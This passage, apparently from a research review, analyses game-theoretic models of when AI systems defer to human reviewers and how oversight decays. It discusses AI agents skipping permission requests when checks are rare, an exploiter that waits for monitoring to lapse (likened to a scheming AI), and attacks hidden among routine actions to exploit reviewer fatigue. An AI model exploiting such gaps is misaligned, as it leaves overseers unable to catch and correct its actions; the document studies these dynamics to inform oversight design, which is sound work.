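Suppose the reviewer's catch rate is now 10% but will be 64% tomorrow morning. The expected costs for two different actions are:

| | 5% chance of harm | 40% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 2.5 | 20 |
| Ask now | 3.25 | 19 |
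| Hold the action and ask tomorrow | 1.9 + cost of delay | 8.2 + cost of delay |

Holding the low-risk action is worthwhile only if the loss from delay is less than 0.6 units, while holding the high-risk action is worthwhile even if that loss is as high as 10 units. The agent can also drop an action whose benefit is smaller than its expected loss, or look for a safer way to do the same job.

Holding actions overnight works best when the reviewer is tired. If the reviewer has come to trust the agent too much, waiting until morning will do little, and the agent may need a different reviewer. The agent also can't hold everything, because ten actions held overnight become ten extra requests the next day. Its training has to penalize delay, or the agent could learn to hold any action that might earn it a penalty, much as Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

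### What the example leaves out

Nobody has measured whether catch rates fall in a straight line as requests increase, or how steeply. The example also assumes that the catch rate depends only on that day's requests and recovers as soon as the agent asks less. Attention may not recover so reliably. In the experiment with user-written rules, participants who wrote rules received fewer prompts about overreaching actions than the other groups but approved more of them. But they saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to review case by case, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fewer prompts.

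Overrides are also a less reliable sign of harm in practice than in the example. People reject harmless actions because they prefer another approach or misunderstand the request. An agent that counted these rejections as caught errors would overestimate the benefit of asking.

The example assumes that nobody is trying to exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among routine ones. When the agent asked about 88% of routine actions, hiding the attack among 50 of them gave it a 40% chance of getting past the reviewer. When the agent asked about only 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 routine actions.

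Finally, the example leaves out evidence from sources other than the reviewer. A developer soon notices a missing folder, for instance. A complaint that reaches the agent or its maker can correct a record that showed no errors, but errors that cause no visible damage stay unrecorded.

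## What do games between a learning AI and a learning overseer predict?

In the worked example of missing feedback, the agent changed how often it asked, while the reviewer's attention followed a fixed rule. Game theory covers the case where both sides choose. A player's *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does. A pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing alone, though both might gain by changing together.

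Learning is harder when the AI and its overseer are both learning, because each is learning about the other, whose behavior keeps changing. Suppose a reviewer approves every request for a month without reading it. An agent that tries asking during that month learns, correctly, that asking achieves nothing. If the reviewer starts reading requests the next month, that lesson is out of date. Whether the two end up with good oversight, with none, or cycling between the two depends largely on whether they have the same goals and what information each has.

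### The Off-Switch Game

The simplest model, from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), has one decision and no learning. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what *U* is. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Both get *U* if the action happens and 0 if it doesn't.

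Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A rational human who knows *U* allows the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Its gain over the best alternative is

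Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }

which here is the smaller of 8 and 4.

Whether the robot should wait for the human depends on how good the human's judgment is. If the human blocks half of the harmful actions but also 30% of the good ones, waiting is worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.6. Acting without waiting is worth 8 − 4 = 4, so the robot should act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

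If the human approves everything, waiting and acting are worth the same to the AI, so acting is better if asking reduces the payoff even slightly. The original off-switch game leaves out this reduction, and Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, cite a proof that the original game's main results hold only if getting human feedback doesn't reduce the payoff.

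Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that the human allows an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a less reliable human. If *β* is 5, the human allows an action worth −1 about 45% of the time but one worth −20 only 2% of the time. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, however, approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions about human error typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of error.

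Garber and colleagues drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI does. In their example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows which version its code was written for. The four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
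| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code and asks only about modern code. So an AI that shares the human's goals should not always defer, even to a perfectly rational human. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less often under the best joint strategy.

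### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati extend the Off-Switch Game to a series of decisions and let both sides learn. As described earlier, the AI acts or asks at each step while the reviewer trusts or oversees. In the main version, both players receive the same reward, which includes a large penalty for an unsafe action and small costs for each request and each act of oversight. In Overman and Bayati's first experiment, the penalty was 50 and the two costs were 0.1 each. When the proposed action is unsafe, the outcomes and payoffs are therefore:

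| | Reviewer trusts | Reviewer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts | Action runs: −50 | Action runs: −50.1 |
| AI asks | Action runs: −50.1 | Reviewer corrects or stops it: −0.2 |

If the action is safe, the 50 disappears, and acting and trusting are best whatever the other player does.

For an unsafe action, it is an equilibrium for the AI to ask and the reviewer to oversee, and this is by far the best outcome. But it is also an equilibrium for the AI to act without asking and the reviewer to trust it. If the reviewer trusts the AI, asking lowers the payoff by 0.1 and changes nothing else. The same is true of overseeing if the AI doesn't ask. Neglect can therefore be stable even when the AI and the reviewer want exactly the same thing.

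With these numbers it is only barely stable. If the reviewer oversees with probability *y*, asking is worthwhile when 50*y* > 0.1, so the reviewer needs to oversee just over one unsafe step in 500. If the harm were 1 instead of 50, the reviewer would have to oversee more than one in ten.

### Potential games

A *potential game* has a single function, the potential *Φ*, that captures every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes strategy alone, that player's payoff *V* changes by exactly as much as the potential:

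*V*(new) − *V*(old) = *Φ*(new) − *Φ*(old)

In a *Markov* potential game, *V* is the long-run value of a strategy over a series of situations. Any game in which the players share one reward is a potential game, because the shared value is itself the potential. When each player takes small steps to raise its own payoff, those steps also raise the potential, so the players don't cycle through the same strategies.

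Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, proved that such learners come within any chosen distance *ε* of an equilibrium. The number of steps grows no faster than 1/*ε*² if they know which small changes would help, and no faster than 1/*ε*⁶ if they have to estimate this from experience. Under the second bound, halving *ε* could take 64 times as many steps. Different equilibria can have different payoffs, and the proof doesn't show which one the learners will reach, so the AI could settle on acting and the overseer on trusting it even when the action is unsafe.

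Overman and Bayati's first theorem gives conditions under which, if an AI gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the reviewer does not lose. The two must be playing a potential game, in which each player's value is a shared function, called the potential, plus a term that depends only on the other player's strategy. The reviewer's extra term also must not fall when the AI acts instead of asking, which means that the reviewer gets no separate benefit from being asked. The reviewer then does not lose because the AI's gain raises the potential and the reviewer's extra term doesn't fall.

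This is almost trivial when the AI and the reviewer share a reward, because their values are then the same number. When their rewards differ, the conditions are demanding. In one version from Overman and Bayati, the reviewer can only shut the system down, and must value the outcome of the proposed action at least as much as the AI does. This excludes cases where the AI favors a risky action more than the reviewer does.

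They also prove a weaker guarantee for players who share most of their reward. If each player's private reward is at most *κ* per step, then whenever the AI gains by acting, the reviewer can lose at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight on each step relative to the one before. In one of their experiments *κ* was 0.5, and with a *γ* of 0.99 the limit is 200, four times the penalty for an unsafe action. The pair did well in that experiment, but the theorem wouldn't have ruled out serious harm.

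The first theorem also holds the reviewer's strategy fixed while the AI changes, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who pays less attention because requests have become rare.

The second theorem concerns how little oversight is enough. It assumes that the players share a reward and that at least one pair of strategies never lets an unsafe action through. Among such pairs, the one with the lowest combined burden of asking and overseeing is an equilibrium only in the sense that neither player can reduce that burden alone without letting an unsafe action through. Because the theorem compares only perfectly safe strategies, it doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which the AI acts and the reviewer trusts. Overman and Bayati show that a large enough penalty makes the best joint strategy safe if every unsafe strategy has at least some minimum chance of causing a violation, but learners may still stop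 at a worse equilibrium.

A reviewer's mistakes can also make the second theorem inapplicable, because it requires a perfectly safe pair of strategies. If the agent can't avoid proposing some unsafe actions and the reviewer catches only 90% of them, no such pair exists.

### Lava and smart locks

Overman and Bayati tested the game in two settings, both with a simulated reviewer. In the first, they trained an agent to cross a 10-by-12 grid, then added lava at three places along its usual routes. After that, the agent learned only when to ask, and the reviewer only when to oversee. The agent still chose its moves as before, and the reviewer didn't know the way to the goal. Whenever the agent asked and the reviewer oversaw, the program chose a random move that avoided the lava.

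Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%. In a variant, the AI was penalized 0.05 for each request and the reviewer 0.5 for each act of oversight. The pair still avoided the lava. The AI asked at about 40% of steps, and the reviewer oversaw at about 32%.

Training ran for 2,500 rounds of 32 trips each, or 80,000 trips across a very small grid. No real reviewer could practise that much, especially on mistakes that do real damage.

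The second experiment used two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, one as the AI and one as the reviewer. Overman and Bayati turned 144 scenarios about assistants that use software tools into short sequences of safe and risky steps. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to give smart lock access, starting at 8 p.m., to everyone who was invited to a party by email. The assistant could let in the wrong people or, since the user gave no end time, give the guests permanent access.

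Each request and each act of oversight lowers the score by 3. In the smart-lock scenario, never asking scores −32 on average, and asking and overseeing at every step scores about −18. Asking and overseeing only at the two risky steps scores about 21.

The researchers trained the models on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30, repeating the process ten times. At risky steps, the AI asked about 99% of the time and the reviewer oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the AI asked 3.9% of the time and the reviewer oversaw 2.7% of the time. Two separate models can therefore learn to focus oversight on risky steps without discussing it.

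Neither experiment shows that a pair can escape neglect. When training began, the language models already asked and oversaw at about 85% of risky steps, and they had been instructed to do so if an action could be risky. At the step where the assistant sets how long the guests have access, acting alone has an expected penalty of 30 and a request has a penalty of 3. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the reviewer oversees more than roughly 10% of the time, and both models started far above that level.

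The simulation was also more forgiving than real work. Oversight always prevented the violation, and both learners received the penalty whenever one occurred, so unnoticed errors could not mislead either one. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

### When only the AI knows the danger

The Oversight Game gives both players the same information, but *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies an AI that knows whether its proposal is harmful and a human who doesn't. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from the top of a storage rack. The robot's sensors can detect a damaged bracket that the operator on the floor can't see. The grasp is worth +430 on average if the rack is sound and −840 if it is damaged, mainly because the stack would probably topple.

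The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so the grasp seems worth

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

Stopping the robot is worth 0, so the operator trusts it and would stop the grasp only if the chance of damage seemed higher than 430/1,270, or about 34%. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, and the robot expects the operator to trust it whether it asks or not. It therefore goes ahead without asking, even when it knows that the rack is damaged. This happens although both want the same result and each has responded sensibly to the other.

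The problem disappears if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found damage, because the operator can then infer the danger from the request. Tong also makes the robot unsure of the operator's priorities, with a 50% chance that this operator would want to stop a harmful grasp. The average gain over never asking is then

0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

Asking about a damaged rack is worthwhile if the chance that the operator would want to stop the grasp is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold doesn't depend on how rare damaged racks are, because the robot asks only when it has found one.

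The operator benefits from heeding the robot's requests only if the robot doesn't ask about too many sound racks. With the same payoffs and a 30% chance of damage, the robot could ask about up to 84% of sound racks before the operator would do better to ignore its requests. If only 1% of racks were damaged, the limit would be about 2%. A safer AI therefore has to be much more selective to keep its requests informative, at least for people who can't inspect the danger themselves. Claude Code originally asked before every command by default, so a request didn't indicate that a command was risky.

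Repeated rounds can correct the failure in two ways. The first is that the operator learns from accidents. In Tong's repeated game, the robot's private knowledge stays the same from round to round, as if the rack remained damaged. A grasp from a damaged rack topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time, and a grasp from a sound rack never does. The rest of the time, a damaged rack gives a normal pick with some instability later. That outcome is twice as likely from a damaged rack as from a sound one, so it raises the operator's estimate of the probability of damage from 30% to 46%. One grasp from a damaged rack is therefore always enough to make the operator willing to stop the next, but the average loss from that grasp is 840.

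Learning takes much longer when the signs of harm are weak. Suppose the operator starts with a 1% estimate, and the only sign is a minor fault that follows 10% of harmful grasps and 5% of safe ones. If the operator still intervenes only when the estimate exceeds 34%, Tong's formula puts the average number of harmful grasps before intervention between 190 and 224.

The second way is for the robot to ask whenever it finds damage, even though the operator will ignore the first request. An operator who knows that the robot asks only about damage will believe the warning from the next round onward. The pair loses value from one bad grasp and from every request, including those in later rounds. Tong proves that this beats never asking if the chance that the operator would want to stop the grasp is above the earlier threshold divided by the discount factor, which is 12.5% when the discount factor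 is 0.95. Tong doesn't establish whether it also beats waiting for an accident.

Both remedies work because the danger persists. But a coding agent may face a different risk with every command, and an accident with one command is little help in predicting the risk of the next. The reviewer can learn how often the agent is wrong overall, but may still have to rely on the agent's requests to know when it is wrong.

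### When interests conflict

An AI could gain by skipping a request if its training rewards finished tasks and penalises interruptions, while somebody else bears the harm. A standard model of such conflicts is the inspection game, which Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, apply to crime and policing. Suppose that an AI ought to ask about an action. It gains 1 by wrongly skipping the request but loses 3 if a check reveals this. A check costs the reviewer 1, and catching a skipped request saves 5:

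| | Reviewer checks | Reviewer doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| AI skips the request | AI −3, reviewer −1 | AI +1, reviewer −5 |
| AI asks | AI 0, reviewer −1 | AI 0, reviewer 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the AI skips asking, the reviewer should check, and if the reviewer checks, the AI should ask. But once the AI asks, the reviewer should stop checking, and then the AI does better by skipping again.

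The only equilibrium is mixed, with both players choosing at random. If the reviewer checks with probability *y*, skipping is worth 1 − 4*y* to the AI, which is zero when *y* is a quarter. If the AI skips with probability *x*, a check gains the reviewer 5*x* − 1 on average, which is zero when *x* is a fifth. So the reviewer checks 25% of the time, the AI skips 20% of the time, and in 15% of cases the AI skips a request and the reviewer doesn't catch it.

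A harsher penalty for the AI doesn't reduce skipping at this equilibrium. If the AI lost 9 when caught instead of 3, the reviewer would check only 10% of the time, the AI would still skip 20% of requests, and uncaught skips would rise to 18% of requests. If the reviewer instead lost half as much by checking, the AI would skip only 10%.

Simple learners may never settle at this point. Suppose that each player gradually shifts toward whichever choice currently pays better, and that both learn at the same speed:

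d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 4*y*)

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(5*x* − 1)

When skipping is rare, checks seldom find anything, so checking falls. Skipping then becomes profitable and spreads until checks pay again. As checking recovers, skipping falls, and the cycle starts over. Throughout, the quantity

*x*(1 − *x*)⁴ × *y*(1 − *y*)³

stays constant. It is highest at the equilibrium, so a pair that starts anywhere else can't get there. If both start at 50%, the skipping rate swings between about 2% and 58%, and the checking rate between about 3% and 67%.

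Ishikawa and Fontanari show that the average rates over a full cycle equal the equilibrium rates. An annual report could therefore show a steady 20% and 25%, even if the reviewer checked almost nothing for part of the year while skipping rose. Ishikawa and Fontanari also find that heavy penalties can suppress violations after all when chance variation in finite populations breaks the cycle.

Other learning methods also produce this cycling. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that players using a broad family of learning methods keep returning close to their starting strategies in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. This holds even if the two players use different methods from the family. The inspection game isn't zero-sum as written, but rescaling the reviewer's payoffs gives it the same incentives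 as a zero-sum game.

Other learners behave differently. If each player responds only to the other's last choice, they repeat a cycle of four steps, and the AI skips half the time. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) notes that players who respond to the other's entire record converge in games like this one. In the paper's own model, players who adapt quickly cycle or behave chaotically. Players who choose carelessly or have little at stake settle, but possibly far from the equilibrium and closer to choosing each option half the time. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) finds that learners who know only their own payoffs sometimes reach a mixed equilibrium, but not in general.

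The cycle also depends on the reviewer reacting to the AI. If the reviewer checked 30% of the time regardless of what the AI did, the AI would never gain by skipping, so a well-informed AI would always ask. The reviewer's average loss would be 0.3, compared with 1 at the equilibrium. But the reviewer would then never find anything by checking, and people are most inclined to stop checking when they find nothing.

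### What decides the outcome

Pangallo and colleagues' classification explains most of the differences between these games. When an AI and its reviewer share interests, they are in a game where players gain by matching each other's choices, and fast learners settle at one of several stable points. When their interests are opposed, best responses form a loop, and fast learners usually don't settle. Even with shared interests, the two may not settle at the better point, as the example of the warehouse robot and its operator shows.

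How well the reviewer checks also matters. Take a risky step with an expected harm of 30 and costs of 3 each for asking and overseeing, close to those in the smart-lock scenario, but let the reviewer catch only some of the harm:

| Catch rate when overseeing | Stable outcomes | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Act and trust | Act and trust |
| 10% to 20% | Both | Act and trust |
| Above 20% | Both | Ask and oversee |

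In the middle row, the pair can get stuck with oversight that produces a net loss. At a catch rate of 15%, asking and overseeing together subtract 6 from the payoffs and prevent harm that would have subtracted 4.5, but neither player can gain by being the only one to stop.

Temporary fatigue could have lasting effects for the same reason. If a reviewer's catch rate drops from 60% to 5% during an exhausting month, the AI does better to stop asking and the reviewer does better to stop overseeing. This pattern remains stable after the reviewer recovers, because the AI would gain by asking again only if the reviewer were already overseeing more than a sixth of risky steps.

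The Oversight Game, Tong's model and the inspection game omit this process because they fix the costs and effectiveness of oversight in advance. Turan instead treats attention as a limited resource to allocate across requests. Overman and Bayati's framework could include tiredness as part of the situation, and with a shared reward it would still be a potential game. But a tired reviewer who sometimes misses an unsafe action could violate the condition for the second theorem.

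Habit is harder to include in these games because the players keep responding to their payoffs. In the inspection game, when the inspected player skips often, the few remaining checks start to catch it, and the inspector goes back to checking. A person in the habit of not checking would catch nothing, so skipping would keep rising without bringing the checks back. The cycle would then stop at its worst point, with frequent skipping and no checks.

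## What happens when many users and developers adapt to one another?

In a game between one AI and one overseer, each player responds only to the other. A real developer sells the same system to many people, who also see how their colleagues use it. A user who never checks the system may be safe only because other users check it, and careless habits can spread between users.

Evolutionary game theory studies such populations. Players don't work out the best response to everyone else. They follow simple strategies and copy the ones that do well. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, simulated 100 players who sometimes compare their average payoff per round with another player's. If the other player earns *D* more, the chance of copying that player's strategy is

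1/(1 + e^(−*βD*))

With *β* at 0.1, as in the simulations, a player has a 52.5% chance of copying a strategy that earns one point more than their own and a 47.5% chance of copying one that earns one point less. Better strategies therefore spread slowly, and a worse one can spread through the population by chance. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

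In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) define trust as reduced monitoring, meaning that the more you trust a partner, the less often you check what they did. This definition treats trust as a behaviour rather than an attitude, so researchers can measure it by counting checks.

Han and colleagues studied trust in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperating partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. Checking what the partner did reduces a player's earnings. A constant checker checks every round, cooperates at first, and then copies the partner's last move. An occasional checker starts the same way, but after seeing three more cooperative moves than cheating ones, they keep cooperating and check only a quarter of the time. If one of those checks reveals cheating, they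 return to constant checking for good.

Suppose each check lowers a player's payoff by 0.25 and the game lasts 50 rounds. Two constant checkers each check 50 times and earn 0.75 per round, while two occasional checkers each check about 15 times and earn 0.93. In the simulations, occasional checking was the most common strategy when a check lowered the payoff by up to about 0.3, though constant checking did equally well when checks didn't lower it at all. When checks lowered the payoff a lot, most players cheated every time.

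Perret and colleagues extended the analysis to games that give players less reason to cheat. Occasional checking remained common, but it increased cooperation most where cheating was most tempting. It helped little in the Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the partner cooperates too. Once cooperation is established in that game, players can cooperate without checking.

When players sometimes cheated by accident, occasional checking helped in all the games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it helped most when accidents happened in 2% to 3% of moves. A constant checker notices every accident and retaliates, which can end cooperation for many rounds, whereas an occasional checker misses most of them and keeps cooperating. This benefit probably doesn't extend to reviewing AI. A reviewer who notices a mistake can correct it and keep using the system, so overlooking it has no advantage.

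### A partner that waits for the checks to stop

Calculations of how much checking is worthwhile usually assume that the AI's error rate does not depend on how much people check. That assumption fails if the partner being checked cheats because checks have become rare. Han and colleagues included an exploiter that cooperates until the other player begins to trust it and then cheats in every round.

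After three rounds of a 50-round game, 47 remain. Cheating a trusting partner earns twice as much as cooperating, but earns nothing once the partner has found out. Leaving aside the cost of checks, the exploiter therefore gains if it can cheat for more than half of the remaining rounds. On average, it can cheat for about four rounds if the partner checks a quarter of the time, and about 21 if the partner checks one round in 25, which is still slightly too few. If the partner checks one round in 30, the average rises to about 24, and exploitation earns more than cooperation.

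In the simulations, exploiters also took over at moderate checking costs when players who trusted their partners checked too rarely. Exploiters did best in short games with very high stakes, because there were too few rounds for later cooperation to make up for the first loss. Perret and colleagues found that cutting the checking rate from 25% to 4% reduced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but increased it in the games where cheating was less tempting.

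Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to a scheming AI, which appears to share its developers' goals while they watch it and pursues other goals once they stop. The simulated exploiter knows exactly when its partner starts to trust it, which Han and colleagues call the worst case. An AI would have to infer this from how people respond to it. The exploiter is too pessimistic a model for an AI that only makes ordinary mistakes, because those happen whether or not people are checking.

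### When developers choose whether to be safe

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and developers as separate populations. Members of each population copy one another. Each developer makes either a safe system, which costs more to make, or an unsafe one, which a regulator may penalize. A user who checks learns whether the system is safe and stops using it if it isn't.

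In one set of simulations, each user dealt with a developer for ten rounds. A safe system was worth 4 per round to the user, and the developer also earned 4 for each round of use. An unsafe system cost the user 0.8. Safety cost the developer 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe system was only 0.1. If a check costs 0.5, the average payoffs per round are:

| User's strategy | Safe system: user | Safe system: developer | Unsafe system: user | Unsafe system: developer |
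|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use, never check | 4.00 | 3.50 | −0.80 | 3.90 |
| Check every round | 3.50 | 3.50 | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| Check less after three safe rounds | 3.76 | 3.50 | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| Check less after three unsafe rounds | 3.50 | 3.50 | −0.32 | 0.39 |
| Never use | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

If the system is safe, users do best by never checking. But if nobody checks, the developer earns more from an unsafe system. Users who check will abandon an unsafe system after the first round, so the developer earns very little from them. With these payoffs, and assuming everyone tries the system, an unsafe one is more profitable only when more than about 89% of users never check. So if one user in eight checks, the other seven are protected, and each user has a reason to leave the checking to somebody else.

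Bashir and colleagues find three simple long-run outcomes. In the first, developers make unsafe systems and nobody uses them. This is stable whenever unsafe systems harm their users, because a developer without customers gains nothing by paying for safety. In the second, everyone uses unsafe systems. This is stable if those systems benefit users overall and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. The good outcome, in which everyone uses safe systems, is stable if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

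Bashir and colleagues conclude that the good outcome also requires checking to be easy enough that users keep doing it at least occasionally. However, the outcome's stability doesn't depend on how easy checking is. Once everyone uses safe systems without checking, the penalty alone deters developers from making unsafe ones. In the model, the regulator can impose this penalty without users' help. How easy checking is matters because it affects whether the population reaches the good outcome, and because users' checks can deter developers from making unsafe systems when the penalty is too small.

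The simulations with the small penalty show this second effect. When checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly, developers soon all made safe systems. When each check reduced it by 0.5, an eighth of the benefit of a safe system, the population cycled. Users stopped checking, developers turned to unsafe systems, and more watchful users then displaced the careless ones. When each check reduced it by 1, users again stopped checking and developers exploited them, but this time most users abandoned the technology and didn't return.

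Cooperation was more robust when simulated users and developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others. At a checking cost of 1, enough users still checked occasionally to keep most developers making safe systems, and cooperation collapsed only at a cost of 2. When users and developers tried a random strategy 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers still made safe systems at a cost of 2, because the random experiments kept some checks going even when they seemed pointless. When they learned four times as fast, all developers were making unsafe systems by a cost of 1.5, because users gave up checking before developers had responded to the lack of checks.

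In this model, a system is either safe or unsafe from the first round, so developers can't imitate Han and colleagues' exploiter. A user who plans to relax after three good rounds therefore catches an unsafe system just as quickly as one who checks every time. Occasional checking would probably protect users less from a developer that won their trust with a safe system and then released a worse update.

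### What carries over to deferral

In Bashir and colleagues' model, developers choose whether a system is safe, but the model doesn't include requests for permission. One could treat an agent that asks before every risky action as the safe system and one that skips some of those requests as the unsafe one. A developer who chooses safety would then give up speed and convenience by making the agent ask.

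Some of the results should still hold. People who check an agent's work make it riskier for the developer to skip requests, which also protects users who never check. Users also check less when an agent behaves well, which can later make it profitable for the developer to lower its standards.

But requests also take up users' time, whereas in the model the burden of safety falls only on the developer. If users prefer agents that interrupt them less, competition could push developers toward agents that ask too little, even when the agents' mistakes harm users. The model also leaves out the opposite problem, an agent that asks so often that people stop reading. The model's users never tire, and their checks always give the right answer. With a catch rate like the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, many users could check an unsafe agent's requests, miss the problem, and keep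 using the agent.

### When people copy each other's carelessness

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who learn from their own experience and from their peers. At each of 100 steps, a person solves a task alone, accepts an AI's answer unchecked, or verifies the answer. Verifying reveals how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked gives weaker evidence that tends to make the AI look better than it is.

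Biswas measures overreliance by counting 1 each time someone accepts a wrong answer unchecked and 0.5 for a partly right one, then averaging over all decisions. The score is an imperfect measure of neglect. If an AI is right 80% of the time and partly right another 10%, someone who always accepts its answers unchecked scores 0.15, even if checking isn't worth the effort. Biswas therefore also reports regret, the value a person loses by not making the best choice.

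With a poor AI and hard tasks, overreliance was about 0.30, and people verified answers 29% of the time. Sharing experiences with peers made people's trust levels more similar but barely changed overreliance. Biswas then made accepting answers unchecked more attractive to people who saw their peers doing it. As this influence grew, overreliance rose to about 0.51 and verification fell to almost zero, although neither the AI nor the tasks had changed.

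A simplified version of the model shows when such influence could cause a sudden collapse. Let *u* be the share of people who accept answers unchecked, *s* the strength of social influence, *g* the advantage of being careful when nobody else's behaviour matters, and *θ* how reliably people choose the better option. In a steady state,

*u* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*(*su* − *g*)))

Two stable states can exist only if *θ* × *s* is greater than 4 and *g* lies within a limited range. If *θ* is 10 and *s* is 0.6, that range is about 0.26 to 0.34. When *g* is 0.3, the share of people who skip verification settles at about 7% if it starts low and about 93% if it starts high. A temporary burst of carelessness could therefore raise that share permanently.

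The full simulation changed smoothly instead. Populations that started with high trust ended up in the same state as those that started with low trust at every level of social influence, even when Biswas raised *θ* to 30. People differed in skill and trust, and the advantage of being careful varied with the task, so they didn't all reach the tipping point together. If workplaces behave this way, people should start verifying again once the social influence weakens. But Biswas points out that a gradual decline is also harder to notice.

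Biswas tested three remedies on a population in which moderate social influence had already cut verification to 4%:

| Change | Share of decisions verified | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Make other people's verification visible | 100% | 0.07 |
| Cut the influence of unchecked use by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Cut the cost of verification by three-quarters | 12% | 0.24 |

Making verification visible eliminated overreliance in Biswas's model, but Biswas gave visible verification more than three times as much influence as the unchecked use it had to overcome. Seeing everyone else verify made verification more attractive by as much as the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer. Weaker settings brought only a partial recovery. These results show that visible verification could reverse the decline in principle, but not that it would work better in a real office than making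 verification easier.

### Evidence from people

Neither the trust strategies nor the two models of AI users have parameters estimated from people checking AI. The closest evidence for the trust strategies comes from an earlier experiment with human partners, *Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2014), which paired 152 students for 12 rounds. In each round, the first player could take a safe 15 tokens or trust the second. If trusted, the second player could share, which gave the first player 30 tokens and the second 25, or cheat, which gave the first player 5 and the second 50. Some pairs received the results automatically, while in the others the first player had to choose whether to check.

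When checking was free, first players checked all 233 times they trusted their partner. When a check cost five tokens, they trusted about as often but checked only 47% of the time. Most checked at the start, but after the fifth round most didn't. This pattern is close to that of the simulated occasional checker. People were more likely to cut back if they had found their partner honest in early checks.

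Second players never learned whether anyone had checked them, but they correctly expected checks to become rarer, and many took advantage by cheating in the later rounds. The first players' share of the pair's earnings fell from 47% in the first half to 39% in the second. With free checking, it fell only from 48% to 45%, so the approaching end of the game doesn't explain most of the drop. First players didn't anticipate this, since they expected about as much honesty from their partners as people with free checking did.

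The pairs' total earnings were not significantly lower when checks cost money, so reduced checking mainly shifted money from first players who trusted to their partners. The published version, Goeschl and Jarke (2017), *Trust, but verify?*, adds a condition in which first players could never check. Pairs in that condition still realised almost half of the possible gains from trust. This result may not carry over to AI, because many human partners are honest when nobody can check, while an AI's behaviour depends on how its developer trained it.

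Checking can also change how a human partner behaves. In *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions*, Ma, Sanfey and Ma (2020) note that a partner may resent detailed inquiries and become less willing to return a favour. An AI need not respond that way, so people may check it more freely than they would a colleague.

The evidence on peer influence gives less support to Biswas's model. Alsobay (2024), in *The Effect of Social Information on Reliance and Efficacy in AI-assisted Prediction*, ran a randomised experiment in which people received algorithmic advice and either talked to peers or saw a summary of their peers' decisions. On average, neither kind of social information directly affected trust in the algorithm. Both changed how strongly feedback and explanations affected trust, but Alsobay detected no effect on how well people used the advice. The experiment doesn't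 rule out Biswas's mechanism, because trust can stay the same while people check less to fit in.

Social pressure may also come from the AI itself. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* reports four studies with 1,445 online workers, many of whom followed wrong AI recommendations on simple image-classification tasks. Liel and Zalmanson attribute this partly to the workers' feeling that algorithms have legitimate authority at work. If so, people may accept bad answers even when they can't see what their colleagues do.

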